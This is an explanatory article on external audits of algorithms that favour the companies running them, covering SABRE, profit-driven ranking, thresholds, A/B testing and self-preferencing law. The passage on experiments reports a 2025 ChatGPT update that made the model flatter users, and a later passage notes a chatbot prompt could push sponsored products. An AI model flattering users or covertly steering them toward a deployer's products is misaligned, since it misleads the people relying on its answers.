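# External audits of commercial algorithms that favour the companies running them

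## What an external audit is and who carries it out

An external audit of an algorithm is a test of a company's system by people who neither built it nor work for the company. Companies use such systems to rank products, choose posts and advertisements, block content, set prices and answer questions. The deployer is the company that runs a system and decides what it should achieve. The deployer's interests mostly match its users' interests, since a search engine that returned poor results would soon lose its users. But where those interests differ, a system can favour the company and still satisfy its users. External auditors try to find out whether a system favours the company, and by how much.

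### An airline's reservation screen

American Airlines began working with IBM in 1951 on SABRE, a computer system for seat reservations that launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States had SABRE terminals in their offices. An agent typed in a route and a time, and the screen listed flights by American and its competitors. American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight on the list even when it was a poor match for the request. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how a group inside the company then took up what it called "screen science", which meant picking sorting criteria that matched American's own flights, such as nonstop service or particular connecting points.

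*United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, describes a cruder method through a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's computer adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, sorts it as if it left at 12:30, and lists United first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so a reasonably alert agent would not believe that United's flight is more convenient. But the screen has room for only eight flights, and a few such devices could push a better flight onto a second screen that the agent might never open. The court thought the advantage looked small but was apparently worth millions of dollars to the systems' owners. Agencies with 43 percent of all travel agency revenue used American Airlines' system.

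In testimony to Congress, American's president, Robert Crandall, defended the preferential display of American's flights as "the competitive raison d'etre" of SABRE. Sandvig and colleagues take the testimony from a 1996 book by Thomas Petzinger. The argument has some force, because a company would have little reason to pay for an expensive system that it isn't allowed to use to its own advantage.

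The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, was not persuaded, and it banned biased displays in a rule that took effect in November 1984. The Board and the Justice Department had begun investigating in 1982, after complaints from travel agents and from airlines that owned no reservation system. The rule, as worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), allowed a system to sort flights by "any service criteria that do not reflect carrier identity" and required it to give anyone who asked its current criteria and the weight of each.

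Airlines that owned a reservation system kept much of their revenue advantage after the ban. Rezendes, an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, gave lawmakers the figures four years later in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (1988). The owners' own analyses found that owning a system had raised an airline's revenue by 9 to 24 percent before the ban and by 9 to 15 percent afterwards. The Department of Transportation estimated 12 to 40 percent for the later period. It attributed the advantage to a "halo effect", meaning that agents favoured the airline they did business with every day, and changing a sorting rule would not prevent that.

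Some of the advantage may still have come from the list itself. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) names one possible source, an undue preference for connections on a single airline over connections between two. This criterion mentions no carrier, but it favoured airlines with wide networks, such as American and United. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) later required every system to offer one display without such a blanket preference. Booking figures alone could not have separated the halo effect from the effect of the ranking, so somebody had to test the ranking.

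By 2004 every US airline that had controlled a reservation system had sold its stake. Airline ownership had been the main reason for regulating these systems, so the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended the rules. Conflicts of interest remained, because a deployer can gain from a biased list even if it has no flights of its own to sell. In January 2011 Sabre, by then independent, told travel agencies that it was biasing its displays against American's flights, Business Travel News reported. Several distributors were in dispute with American at the time over its programme for selling tickets directly.

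### Objectives, scores and thresholds

SABRE's list followed rules that people wrote. A nonstop flight ranked above a one-stop flight, and a departure near the requested time ranked above one further from it. Today's systems learn much of how to rank results from data, and an auditor needs a few terms to describe these systems.

A recommender system is a model that selects and orders items for a user. It typically computes a score for each candidate item, such as the estimated probability that this user will buy it, and puts the items with the highest scores at the top. The objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune the model to increase, such as clicks, minutes of viewing, purchases or revenue. If a shop changes the objective from purchases to profit, its own brands will tend to rise wherever they have a higher margin, although no line of code refers to who owns them. American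 needed staff to find criteria that matched its flights, but training a ranking model can find such criteria automatically.

A classifier assigns a case to a category, for example "fraud" or "not fraud". Usually it computes a score and compares it with a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Choosing the threshold means deciding whose losses count. Take a bank whose classifier estimates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. If a missed fraud costs *L* and a wrongly blocked payment costs *c*, then blocking is the cheaper choice when

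*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a missed fraud costs the bank $100 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $5 in lost fees and telephone calls. A threshold of 5/105, or about 0.05, then saves the bank the most money. Counting another $45 for the trouble to the customer whose card fails at the till raises the cost of a wrong block to $50 and the best threshold to 50/150, or about 0.33. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, but the bank blocks many more honest customers at the lower threshold.

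### Three kinds of audit

The word "audit" came to this field from the study of discrimination more than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to measure racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way. They noted that an audit of an algorithm usually targets a single named company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords and drew no conclusion about any one of them.

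Companies also audit themselves or pay others to do it. Researchers often refer to first-party, second-party and third-party audits, which correspond to the columns below.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The deployer | The deployer, or a law that requires the audit | The auditor, or the court or agency behind the audit |
| Who pays | The deployer | The deployer | A university, newsroom, charity, public budget or party to a lawsuit |
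| Who sees the system | Staff, potentially all of it | An outside firm, as far as the contract or the law provides | Usually nobody beyond inputs and outputs; regulators and court experts can obtain more |
| Who may publish | The deployer | Whoever the contract or the law names | The auditor, within legal limits; court experts often work under confidentiality orders |

An internal team has the best view of the algorithm. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) summarises a framework for such teams that Raji and colleagues published in 2020. Its stages are scoping, mapping, collecting internal documents, testing and reflection. Outsiders see hardly any of those documents. But in an internal audit, the deployer can also choose not to investigate a question, or not to disclose the answer. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm does the work,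 but the deployer is still the client, even where a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act makes the audit compulsory.

A dispute over SABRE's profits shows how much the client can affect a study's findings, although these studies examined accounts and not the ranking. American told the US Senate that SABRE earned it an annual return of 18.8 percent. Consultants working for eleven rival airlines put the figure at 65.7 percent. GAO, which worked for neither side and so could criticise both, found faults in each estimate. American had left out revenue from the extra tickets that owning SABRE helped it sell. The consultants had counted some revenue of that kind twice, and they had used net income instead of cash flow, a sounder basis that gave 45.7 percent. GAO declined to offer its own figure because records were missing and the available data were too poor.

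### Who does the work

Academics have produced much of the published research. A computer science group at Northeastern University in Boston shares data and code from its audits on its homepage, *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between computer scientists and lawyers, examined how Amazon picks the default seller of a product and which items it recommends, and expressly left open whether any of it was illegal. According to literature reviews discussed by Harpenau and colleagues, researchers concentrate on search engines, English-language content and Western democracies, so the absence of a finding about some other system often means that nobody has studied it.

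Journalists and campaign groups tend to start from what a customer would notice. In 2012 reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested whether online shops quoted different prices in different places. The consumer organisation behind Consumer Reports (2013) began testing travel websites in 2000 and found what it called disturbing evidence of bias in how they presented fares, the same problem that airline screens had before fares moved onto the web.

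Regulators and court experts can go further because they can compel a company to hand over information. According to *Algorithms* (2021), a paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, outsiders can spot a potentially problematic system without its code or data, but a regulator needs proper means of auditing the system to understand fully how it works and whether it breaks the law. A court expert works for one side in a lawsuit, or for the judge, and can read documents that the other side had to disclose. Litigation can reveal facts that no test of a website would. In American's case against Sabre over the 2011 episode, American's lawyer told the court that Sabre itself had calculated American's lost revenue at $153 million by March of that year, according to Business Travel News. Sabre's lawyers answered that the measures were temporary.

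External auditors can have a stake in the result. The airlines that complained about SABRE wanted the passengers who booked through it, and an expert paid by a litigant has a client, just as a commissioned auditor does. The safeguard against bias is a method that others can check and repeat.

### Deployer bias, error and discrimination

An algorithm shows deployer bias when it departs from neutral treatment in a way that benefits the company running it. To find this bias, auditors compare outcomes that profit the company with similar outcomes that do not. To find ordinary errors, they compare the algorithm's results with the facts, and to find discrimination against a demographic group, they compare results between groups of people. One system can fail more than one of these tests.

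The line between error and deployer bias blurs when errors profit the company running the algorithm. In 1988 Texas Air, which owned Continental and Eastern, accused American and United of deliberately giving travel agents unreliable information about competitors' flights and seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Texas Air Corp. says American and United* (1988) reports an alleged gain of hundreds of millions of dollars. An outside auditor cannot tell a careless wrong entry from a deliberate one, but can check whether wrong entries affect the owner's flights as often as everyone else's. If they mainly affect rivals' flights, the pattern is deployer bias, whether or not anybody planned it. The pattern would not prove intent, because an airline's own system naturally held the best data on that airline's seats, and the airline had little reason to hurry to fix errors about its rivals.

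An algorithm can discriminate without benefiting its deployer. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Her finding, which Penn HCI's lecture slides *AI Auditing* present as an early milestone, does not depend on whether Google profited from the advertisements. Discrimination and deployer bias overlap when a company sorts customers by how much it can charge them. The CMA describes "price walking", in which a firm raises the price a little at each renewal and so charges loyal customers more than new ones. If older people switch less often, the firm's profit comes disproportionately from them, and an auditor would find both deployer bias and age discrimination in its prices, even if the firm had never recorded anyone's age.

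### When the pursuit of profit becomes a fault

Companies build these systems to make money, and users often gain as well. SABRE cut the time needed to book a ticket from as much as three hours to a few minutes, so a traveller may well have been better off with a biased display than with none. The CMA notes that personalised prices can let a firm sell profitably to people who would not have paid the uniform price. Favouring one's own products can also be defended. Supermarkets give their own brands good shelf space, and Dash and colleagues point out that a platform which sells its own goods may have more reason to invest in quality and lower prices, because it keeps more of the benefit. They also note that buyers may face higher search costs and independent sellers may give up, and they conclude that theory alone often cannot settle which effect is larger. Boudreaux (1992), in *Beneficent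 Bias*, argued against regulating the reservation systems.

An audit that shows a company profits from its ranking has not yet shown that anything is wrong. The simplest further evidence would be that the ranking misleads users. A travel agent who thinks a list is ordered by convenience, when the owner's interest has also affected the order, unknowingly gives worse advice. The current US rule on flight displays, in the eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), addresses this by letting a site favour an airline only if a notice at the top of every page of results states that the flights are not in neutral order.

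Disclosure does not help the airline in second place. The harm to rivals depends on whether they can reach customers in some other way. In 1984 Continental stopped paying booking fees to PARS, one of the smaller reservation systems. By Rezendes's account, it resumed after six weeks because it believed it was losing too much revenue to keep withholding the fees. When businesses depend this heavily on a system, its owner can shut out a better competitor, and customers lose a choice they may never learn existed. For this reason, the EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than those of rivals.

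A company's system may also breach a duty that the company owes somebody. British traders, for example, have a general legal duty not to trade unfairly, which includes not leaving out information that a customer needs for an informed choice. Other duties come from contracts. In 2021 American Airlines went to court in Texas to stop Sabre from introducing a new fare display (Skift, 2021). The airline said the display broke their contract by biasing search results towards Delta.

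## Finding where the company's interest could enter the system

American Airlines' staff picked SABRE's sorting criteria by hand. A company that builds a system from data makes comparable choices at several stages, and its interest can enter at any of them. It decides what the system should try to increase, which past outcomes the model should learn to predict and what information the model may use. It sets thresholds, adds rules that override the model and runs experiments to decide which version to keep. If the system is a chatbot, staff also write instructions for it. An auditor should consider each stage before collecting data, because a biased threshold produces different patterns in the data from a biased ranking.

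### The objective

Suppose an online shop has room for one product at the top of a page. It can show a rival's item or its own:

| | Probability of a sale | Profit per sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's item | 0.10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Shop's own item | 0.08 | $3 | $0.24 |

If the shop ranks by the probability of a sale, the rival's item comes first, but ranking by expected profit puts the shop's own item first, even though no rule takes ownership into account. The shop's item would stay on top even if only 4 percent of shoppers bought it, because its expected profit would be 0.04 × $3 = $0.12, more than the rival item's $0.10.

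The shop can get this result while still ranking partly by relevance. If it scores each item by the probability of a sale plus *w* times the expected profit in dollars, its own item moves ahead when 0.08 + 0.24*w* is greater than 0.10 + 0.10*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than one seventh.

Shops have some reason to rank this way. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, proposes a system that picks checkout suggestions by expected contribution margin, which is revenue minus the product's variable cost. A shopper with ordinary burger patties in the basket might see premium patties, which earn the shop $3.00 instead of $1.50, or cheddar, which adds $1.20. In simulations on three public shopping datasets, a recommender that predicted purchases from customers' histories missed 11 to 52 percent of the extra margin that the best offers could earn, even after re-sorting by margin. The sums are small, at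 most about $0.47 a basket in the data from the grocery service Instacart.

Customers reject recommendations that are bad enough, which limits how far a company can favour its own profit. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) describes a simulated platform that recommends its most profitable items among those with a predicted rating above some cut-off. Profit was highest with a cut-off of 4.5. At 4.9 the platform had too few items to choose from, and at 3.0 users turned down many of the suggestions. An auditor should therefore expect a company that pursues profit competently to show people slightly worse items, but seldom terrible ones.

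Senior managers usually set the algorithm's objective, often for mixed reasons. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and turned to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations in the literature: ranking by clicks had favoured videos with misleading titles, and longer sessions also meant more advertising. Both may be true, and an outsider can't tell from the switch alone which mattered more.

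Companies publish clues about what their systems optimise for. *Ranking Policy Learning via Marketplace Expected Value Estimation From Observational Data* (Ebrahimzadeh, Monga and colleagues, 2024), from eBay's search ranking and monetization group, describes training a ranking to maximise the value of users' actions to the marketplace. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says it watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. However, a paper of this kind may describe a system that never went live, and a blog post contains what the company was willing to announce. Even legally required descriptions can mislead. Gamba and colleagues report that early checks of compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act found significant gaps between platforms' documented ranking criteria and what researchers could observe.

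### The training label

A model learns from past cases to predict an outcome, called the training label. A shop that wants to recommend "good" products might use clicks, additions to the basket or orders as the label.

Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, compared these three labels at Galaxus, the Swiss online shop where they work. They trained three models on equally large samples with identical features, and let each model rank the products in the "similar items" box for a share of real customers over twelve days. The model trained on orders raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks, and it slightly reduced clicks. Changing the label takes only a few lines of code. Training on orders may well have benefited customers as well as the shop, because an order is better evidence than a click that somebody wanted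 the product.

The label also affected which products ranked higher. The click model relied on customer ratings, while the order model relied more on sales figures. If a shop's suggestions shift from well-rated products to best-sellers, an outsider might suspect that the company had changed the label, but couldn't confirm it, because the most important feature in all three models was similarity in customers' browsing, which outsiders can't see.

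Analysts and project managers often have as much say over the label as data scientists do. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) draws on six months of fieldwork at an American company. One of its subsidiaries, given the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who needed a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff first defined a good lead as someone a given dealer could finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the staff used credit scores instead. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so they made that the measure of quality.

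This definition did not include whether the loan would be good for the borrower. Nobody had set out to harm borrowers, but the dealers were the paying customers, and credit scores were the available data. A health insurer makes a similar substitution if it uses the cost of a patient's past care to represent how ill the patient is. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests that developers could test several possible labels for bias before choosing one. An auditor who obtains internal documents can check whether the developers did this.

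### The features

Features are the information that a model uses about an item or a user. Amazon's search engine used more than 100 features, including shipping speed, buyers' ratings and recent sales, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019).

Sometimes a feature plainly represents the company's income. According to the CMA, Australia's competition authority found that the hotel comparison site Trivago gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid it, while presenting its comparison as impartial. More often a feature serves both buyers and the company. Dash and colleagues give the example of a marketplace that displays how many sales each seller has completed. Buyers can reasonably want to know this, but it favours large sellers, and the platform's own retail arm is usually among the largest.

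Engineers tend to propose features, and others can veto them. At Amazon, retail executives wanted to add each product's contribution profit to the search algorithm. The company's lawyers refused, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. One source recalled that the lawyers cited the €2.42 billion fine Google received in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

An outsider can test whether a feature matters by changing it and leaving everything else alone. This works well with online investment advisers, which ask customers about their goals and tolerance for risk. Gamba and colleagues summarise audits of such services, carried out between about 2018 and 2020, which found that some questions had no observable effect on the customer's risk category.

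Rankings are harder to test in this way because an auditor can't change a hotel's prices or commission. It may help to recruit the businesses that the ranking affects, since they can make these changes. In 2019 an online travel agency alleged that Booking.com and Expedia pushed hotels down their lists for offering cheaper rooms on rival sites. A hotel that suspects this could lower its price on a rival site for a week and watch its position on Booking.com or Expedia.

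### The threshold

A bank that blocks payments without considering the trouble this causes its customers blocks too many. A platform that screens advertisements or reviews can instead let too many through.

Let *L* be the cost of blocking a legitimate item and *H* the cost of passing a harmful one. (In the bank example these were *c* and *L*.) As with the bank's payments, blocking is worthwhile when the probability that an item is harmful is above the threshold

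*t* = *L* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose a legitimate advertisement brings in $10, so *L* = 10, and a scam advertisement costs the people who see it $100. If the company counts their losses, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09. If it counts only its own expected cost, say $1 for complaints and refunds, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and an advertisement with a 50% chance of being a scam would run.

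It can be sensible to act on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The paper also shows that such decisions depend on only one number, here the ratio of *L* to *H*. A regulator that learns the threshold *t* can calculate this ratio, since *L*/*H* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.91 means the company treats wrongly blocking an item as about ten times as bad as letting a harmful one through.

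The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, and Elkan warns that some common classifiers give estimates that are too extreme. A cut-off of 0.5 in the code doesn't rule out the company's interest, because in principle the company can get the same effect as a different cut-off by changing the mix of training examples, here by using ten times as many legitimate ones. Elkan recommends training the model on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. A company that does so can let the department responsible for the losses set the threshold and change it without retraining the model.

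Outsiders rarely see a system's scores, but they can collect items they know to be harmful or legitimate and count the system's mistakes. A high threshold for blocking lets many harmful items through and blocks few legitimate ones, whereas an inaccurate model makes many mistakes of both kinds. A lopsided count doesn't prove self-interest, since a platform may be sincerely reluctant to remove what people post. The evidence is stronger if the platform keeps content from paying customers but removes the same content from others.

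### Rules applied after the model

A model's ranking usually goes through further steps before users see it. Weiss and colleagues mention in passing that a last step at Galaxus makes small changes to the order for reasons such as marketing constraints. Marketing, legal or policy staff can ask for a re-ordering rule without anyone changing the model.

Google developed algorithms to keep sites with poor content out of its top results. According to the CMA, the European Commission found that these algorithms demoted rival price-comparison services and that Google had exempted its own. The algorithms may have identified poor content accurately, so testing their accuracy could have missed the bias. An auditor had to check whether Google's service had the same faults as the demoted rivals but had escaped demotion.

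Companies can also sell exemptions. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus, began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default and charging larger advertisers for a place on its list. German courts upheld the practice.

Fixed rules tend to produce patterns that a model's scores wouldn't. A model's score normally changes with the search terms, the price and the user. If a shop's own product stays in third place whatever the auditor changes, a fixed rule probably reserves that place for it.

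### Experiments that decide which version is kept

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its system to random groups of users and keeps the one that does better on a chosen measure. Large services run dozens of these tests at once. If revenue is the measure, repeated testing can produce deployer bias that nobody designed.

Keeping only the changes that raise revenue can make a product worse for users, even if every change was proposed by an engineer who wanted to improve it. Suppose a team tests 100 small changes of equal size and keeps the 50 that raise revenue (the figures are invented). If 25 of those help users and 25 hurt them, users end up about where they started and the company is well ahead. But in a mature product, staff have already made most of the improvements that benefit both, so the split may be 20 that help users and 30 that hurt them. Users are then worse off by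 the equivalent of ten changes. Similarly, if a shop earns more on its own brands and judges changes by profit, the changes it keeps will often be ones that happen to sell more of those brands.

*Dark Patterns*, an article for designers, illustrates the same mechanism with the label that marks a search result as an advertisement. A test might show that a smaller "Sponsored" label brings more clicks, but the click rate doesn't measure whether users later lose trust in the site. Google once made its advertisements harder to tell from ordinary results, then reversed the change after a backlash. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that manipulative designs are spreading because firms' tests, which are not public, have shown them to be profitable.

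The Journal's report on Amazon gives a rare inside view of such tests. People who worked on the project said that after the lawyers rejected profit as a feature, executives added it to the metrics used to judge experiments. Engineers tested each proposed feature on a subset of shoppers for weeks, and a dashboard showed its effect on contribution profit beside unit sales. A review committee sent back proposals that scored lower on profit. One person called the resulting features "proxies" for profit, which an outside observer might not recognise and which could also benefit customers.

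Amazon replied that it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said that it had considered long-term profitability for many years and did not decide on that measure alone, and it mentioned a recent change that helped shoppers find same-day deliveries at some cost to profit. The two accounts may both be true, because a measure used to choose between versions of an algorithm is not itself a ranking criterion. The people who worked on the project did not know how much it had helped Amazon's own brands. Any shopper could see one trace of it, a change in the default sorting option from "relevance" to "featured" in the summer before the report.

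In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the A/B tests were positive and the company went ahead. Four employees said that people who tried this version were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). OpenAI's published principles discouraged flattery, and it withdrew the update within days, but the flattering version had done better on measures the company cared about.

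In cases like these, intent is a poor first question for an auditor. The company may not have intended the bias, and can then truthfully deny intent while the bias remains. If it did intend the bias, the results of outside tests would probably look the same. Dash and colleagues point out that a page that steers customers towards the platform's products may disadvantage independent sellers on purpose, or it may reflect what customers prefer. The CMA considers firms responsible for their algorithms' effects, even unintended ones. Intent can still matter in court, but the evidence for it will come from documents and witnesses, as it did at Amazon.

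Outsiders mostly cannot see the experiments. Each change may also be too small to notice, and the CMA warns that the combined effect of many small nudges is hard to see. An auditor has a better chance of detecting that effect by comparing saved copies of the same pages from a year or more apart than by comparing one week with the next.

### Written instructions for chatbots

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. It could, for example, add a few sentences instructing a shopping assistant to favour sponsored products. Editing the prompt can also be faster than replacing the model. After an update made ChatGPT flatter people, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, but restoring the previous model took around 24 hours, starting on the Monday.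 According to an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the system message that the update originally launched with had unintended effects.

Outsiders sometimes see these texts or notice that they have changed. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote about the new ChatGPT prompt days before OpenAI explained its purpose. But even if a prompt contains nothing that favours the company, the behaviour may come from training. OpenAI's account describes how the choice and weighting of training signals affect the finished model's answers.

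### Writing a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the system, the party that loses, the direction of the expected bias and a result that would refute it. "The algorithm serves the company's interests" is too vague to test because almost any result would fit it.

For the shop that may be ranking by profit, the audit should name a specific system, such as the default order of search results on the shop's German website for visitors who are not logged in. The affected parties are rival sellers and the shoppers who would have preferred their products. If the shop ranks by profit, items on which it earns more should appear above items that are equally likely to sell. The claim fails if, among items with similar prices, ratings, delivery times and sales, the more profitable ones rank no higher than the rest. Counting how often the shop recommends its own goods isn't enough. *Measuring Self-Preferencing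 on Digital Platforms* (2023) argues that a platform may have justifiable reasons for recommending its own products more, and that the auditor must ask what each offer deserves given its attributes.

The auditor usually doesn't know the shop's profit on each item and has to use ownership or published commission rates instead. Using both makes it possible to distinguish an algorithm that aims for profit from one with a rule favouring the shop's own items. If the aim is profit, rivals' items with high commissions should rank higher along with the shop's own. If only the shop's own items rank higher, an ownership rule is more likely.

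Other entry points lead to claims of the same form:

| Entry point | System and affected party | Expected direction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A booking site's default list; hotels that charge less elsewhere | A hotel falls after it cuts its price on a rival site | Its position changes no more than that of similar hotels |
| Threshold | A shop's filter for fake reviews; shoppers | Fake praise survives more often than fake criticism | The filter removes both equally often |
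| Experiments | A search page, in copies from two different years; users | Advertisements become harder to tell from other results | Test readers spot them as easily as before |
| Written instructions | A shopping chatbot; makers of products that pay it nothing | It recommends paying partners more often than the same model does without the company's prompt | Both recommend them equally often |

Before looking at the data, the auditor should write down what result would refute the hypothesis, including how large a difference would count. The sample must be big enough to detect a difference of that size. If an auditor runs twenty searches and finds no difference, the shop may still be ranking by profit.

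## Defining what neutral treatment would look like

Every finding of deployer bias depends on a neutral benchmark, a stated account of how the system would behave if the company's interest had no weight. Suppose a shop lists its own phone charger third among forty. An auditor who thinks the list should follow price would report that the shop favours itself, because the charger would come ninth by price. An auditor who thinks it should follow sales would report the opposite, because the charger would come second by sales.

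The 1984 rule on airline displays barred sorting criteria that reflected carrier identity. A ranking can meet that standard and still benefit its owner, as the preference for single-airline connections showed, so a useful benchmark must also address what ranking the items deserve.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a gatekeeper to favour its own services and products over "similar services or products of a third party" in ranking and related indexing and crawling. It also requires the gatekeeper to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking. The Act defines ranking as the prominence that a platform gives to goods or services or the relevance that a search engine gives to results. The definition also covers virtual assistants and cases where the user sees only one result. But the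 Act's list of definitions does not include "similar", and Article 6(5) gives no method for deciding whether two products were treated equally.

The ban applies only to designated gatekeepers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a test of financial size and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The ban also covers only favouring of the gatekeeper's own products. A booking site that moves up the hotels that pay it the highest commission shows deployer bias, but the ban does not cover this because the hotels are not the site's own products.

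Unequal treatment is easiest to recognise when a company reserves a feature for its own services. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in its search results. It found that Google placed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently and gave them visuals and filters that competitors could not use, according to IntelliNews' *EU fines Google €890mn over search self-preferencing, Play Store rules*. The decision covers nine Google services, including a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Denying competitors a filter is favourable treatment however good their services are. Prominent placement is harder to judge, because a service might rank first on merit.

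### Comparing items with the same features

The simplest benchmark for a position is that items with the same observed features should rank alike. The auditor records each item's position, price, rating, delivery time and so on, then fits a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome:

rank = *a* + *b*₁ × price + *b*₂ × rating + … + *ψ* × own + error

Here "own" is 1 for the company's products and 0 for all others. Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a *ψ* of −5 means the company's products rank five places higher than rivals' products with the same observed features. Economists call this approach conditioning on observables.

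The estimate goes wrong when buyers care about something the auditor can't see, such as how rarely a product breaks. If the platform takes that quality into account, the regression gives approximately

estimated *ψ* = true *ψ* + *θ* × *d*,

where *θ* is the change in rank for each extra unit of unseen quality, and *d* is how much more of it the company's products have than rivals' products with the same observed features. Suppose each unit moves an item up two places (*θ* = −2) and the company's products have two units more. A perfectly neutral shop then produces an estimate of −4. If its products had two units less, a shop that unfairly lifted them by four places would appear neutral.

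Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, tested the method on simulated markets of 50 products. The simulated platform ranked products on two qualities, of which the auditor could see only one. The method correctly identified the direction of the bias, or its absence, in 78 percent of cases. When the platform was neutral, however, it was right in only 13 percent, roughly the share of cases in which the unseen quality was unrelated to ownership. With both qualities in the regression, the figure for neutral platforms rose to 93 percent. These percentages depend on how strongly the simulation linked quality to ownership, so they are not error rates for real audits. They do show that a large sample does not prevent such errors, since each simulation run covered 10,000 products.

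Adding more features can cause the opposite error. A marketplace may ship all its own products itself, so that the label "shipped by the platform" nearly identifies them. Suppose it moves every product with that label up five places. Its own products gain and most rivals' products don't, but a regression that includes the label will attribute the gain to shipping and put *ψ* near zero. If the auditor leaves the label out, any real value of fast shipping will count as bias. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, by Haupt, calls such features proxies for ownership and gives return policies and seller ratings as further examples. An auditor can publish results both with and without the label. If the label is the only problem, the true figure lies between them.

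### Comparing how items perform in the same position

An auditor who can see sales, clicks or plays does not need a complete list of features. If a platform ranks its own products higher than a neutral ranking would, they should sell less than the stronger rival products in the same position. Economists had earlier used this reasoning, known as an outcome-based test, to study hiring and bail. If women do better at work than men who received the same score when they applied, the scoring was biased against women.

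Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, applied the test to Spotify's New Music Friday playlists. Spotify's staff, not an algorithm, rank the songs on these lists, but the test works the same way for both. The major record labels together owned about 18 percent of Spotify in 2008 and about 6 percent by 2018, and independent labels worried that Spotify would favour the majors. Across 14,747 top-20 placements in 26 countries during 2017, independent songs attracted fewer streams than major-label songs at the same rank. This means the lists favoured independent songs, placing them about two ranks higher than their streams warranted. The lists also favoured songs by women, by about 1.4 ranks.

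Independent songs ranked about one place worse than major-label songs when the comparison controlled for the artist's earlier streams and for song characteristics such as tempo and danceability, which is the opposite of the outcome-based result for labels. The outcome-based result is more convincing here, because danceability scores and last year's streams are a poor substitute for what a curator learns by listening to a new song.

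For the outcome-based test to work, the ranks must reflect how well the platform expects each item to do. They seem to on Spotify, where over 80 percent of songs ranked first reached a country's daily top 200, compared with about 25 percent of those ranked tenth. Differences in promotion are a bigger worry, since major labels may have advertised their songs more. Aguiar and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only first-week streams, and then adjusting for the songs' places on other playlists, and the result held. Advertising outside Spotify could still explain part of the gap. The test also takes listeners' tastes as given, so if listeners are prejudiced against some kind of music, a playlist that follows the prejudice will pass.

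Spotify may have gained from favouring the independents, since the study suggests that promoting them could weaken the majors' position in royalty negotiations. In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) later found that independent labels' share of the promotion for new music rose from 38 percent in late 2017 to 55 percent by early 2020. This shift partly explains a reported fall in the majors' share of royalties. An auditor who had considered only the majors' shareholdings would have tested only for bias towards the majors and missed Spotify's interest in favouring the independents.

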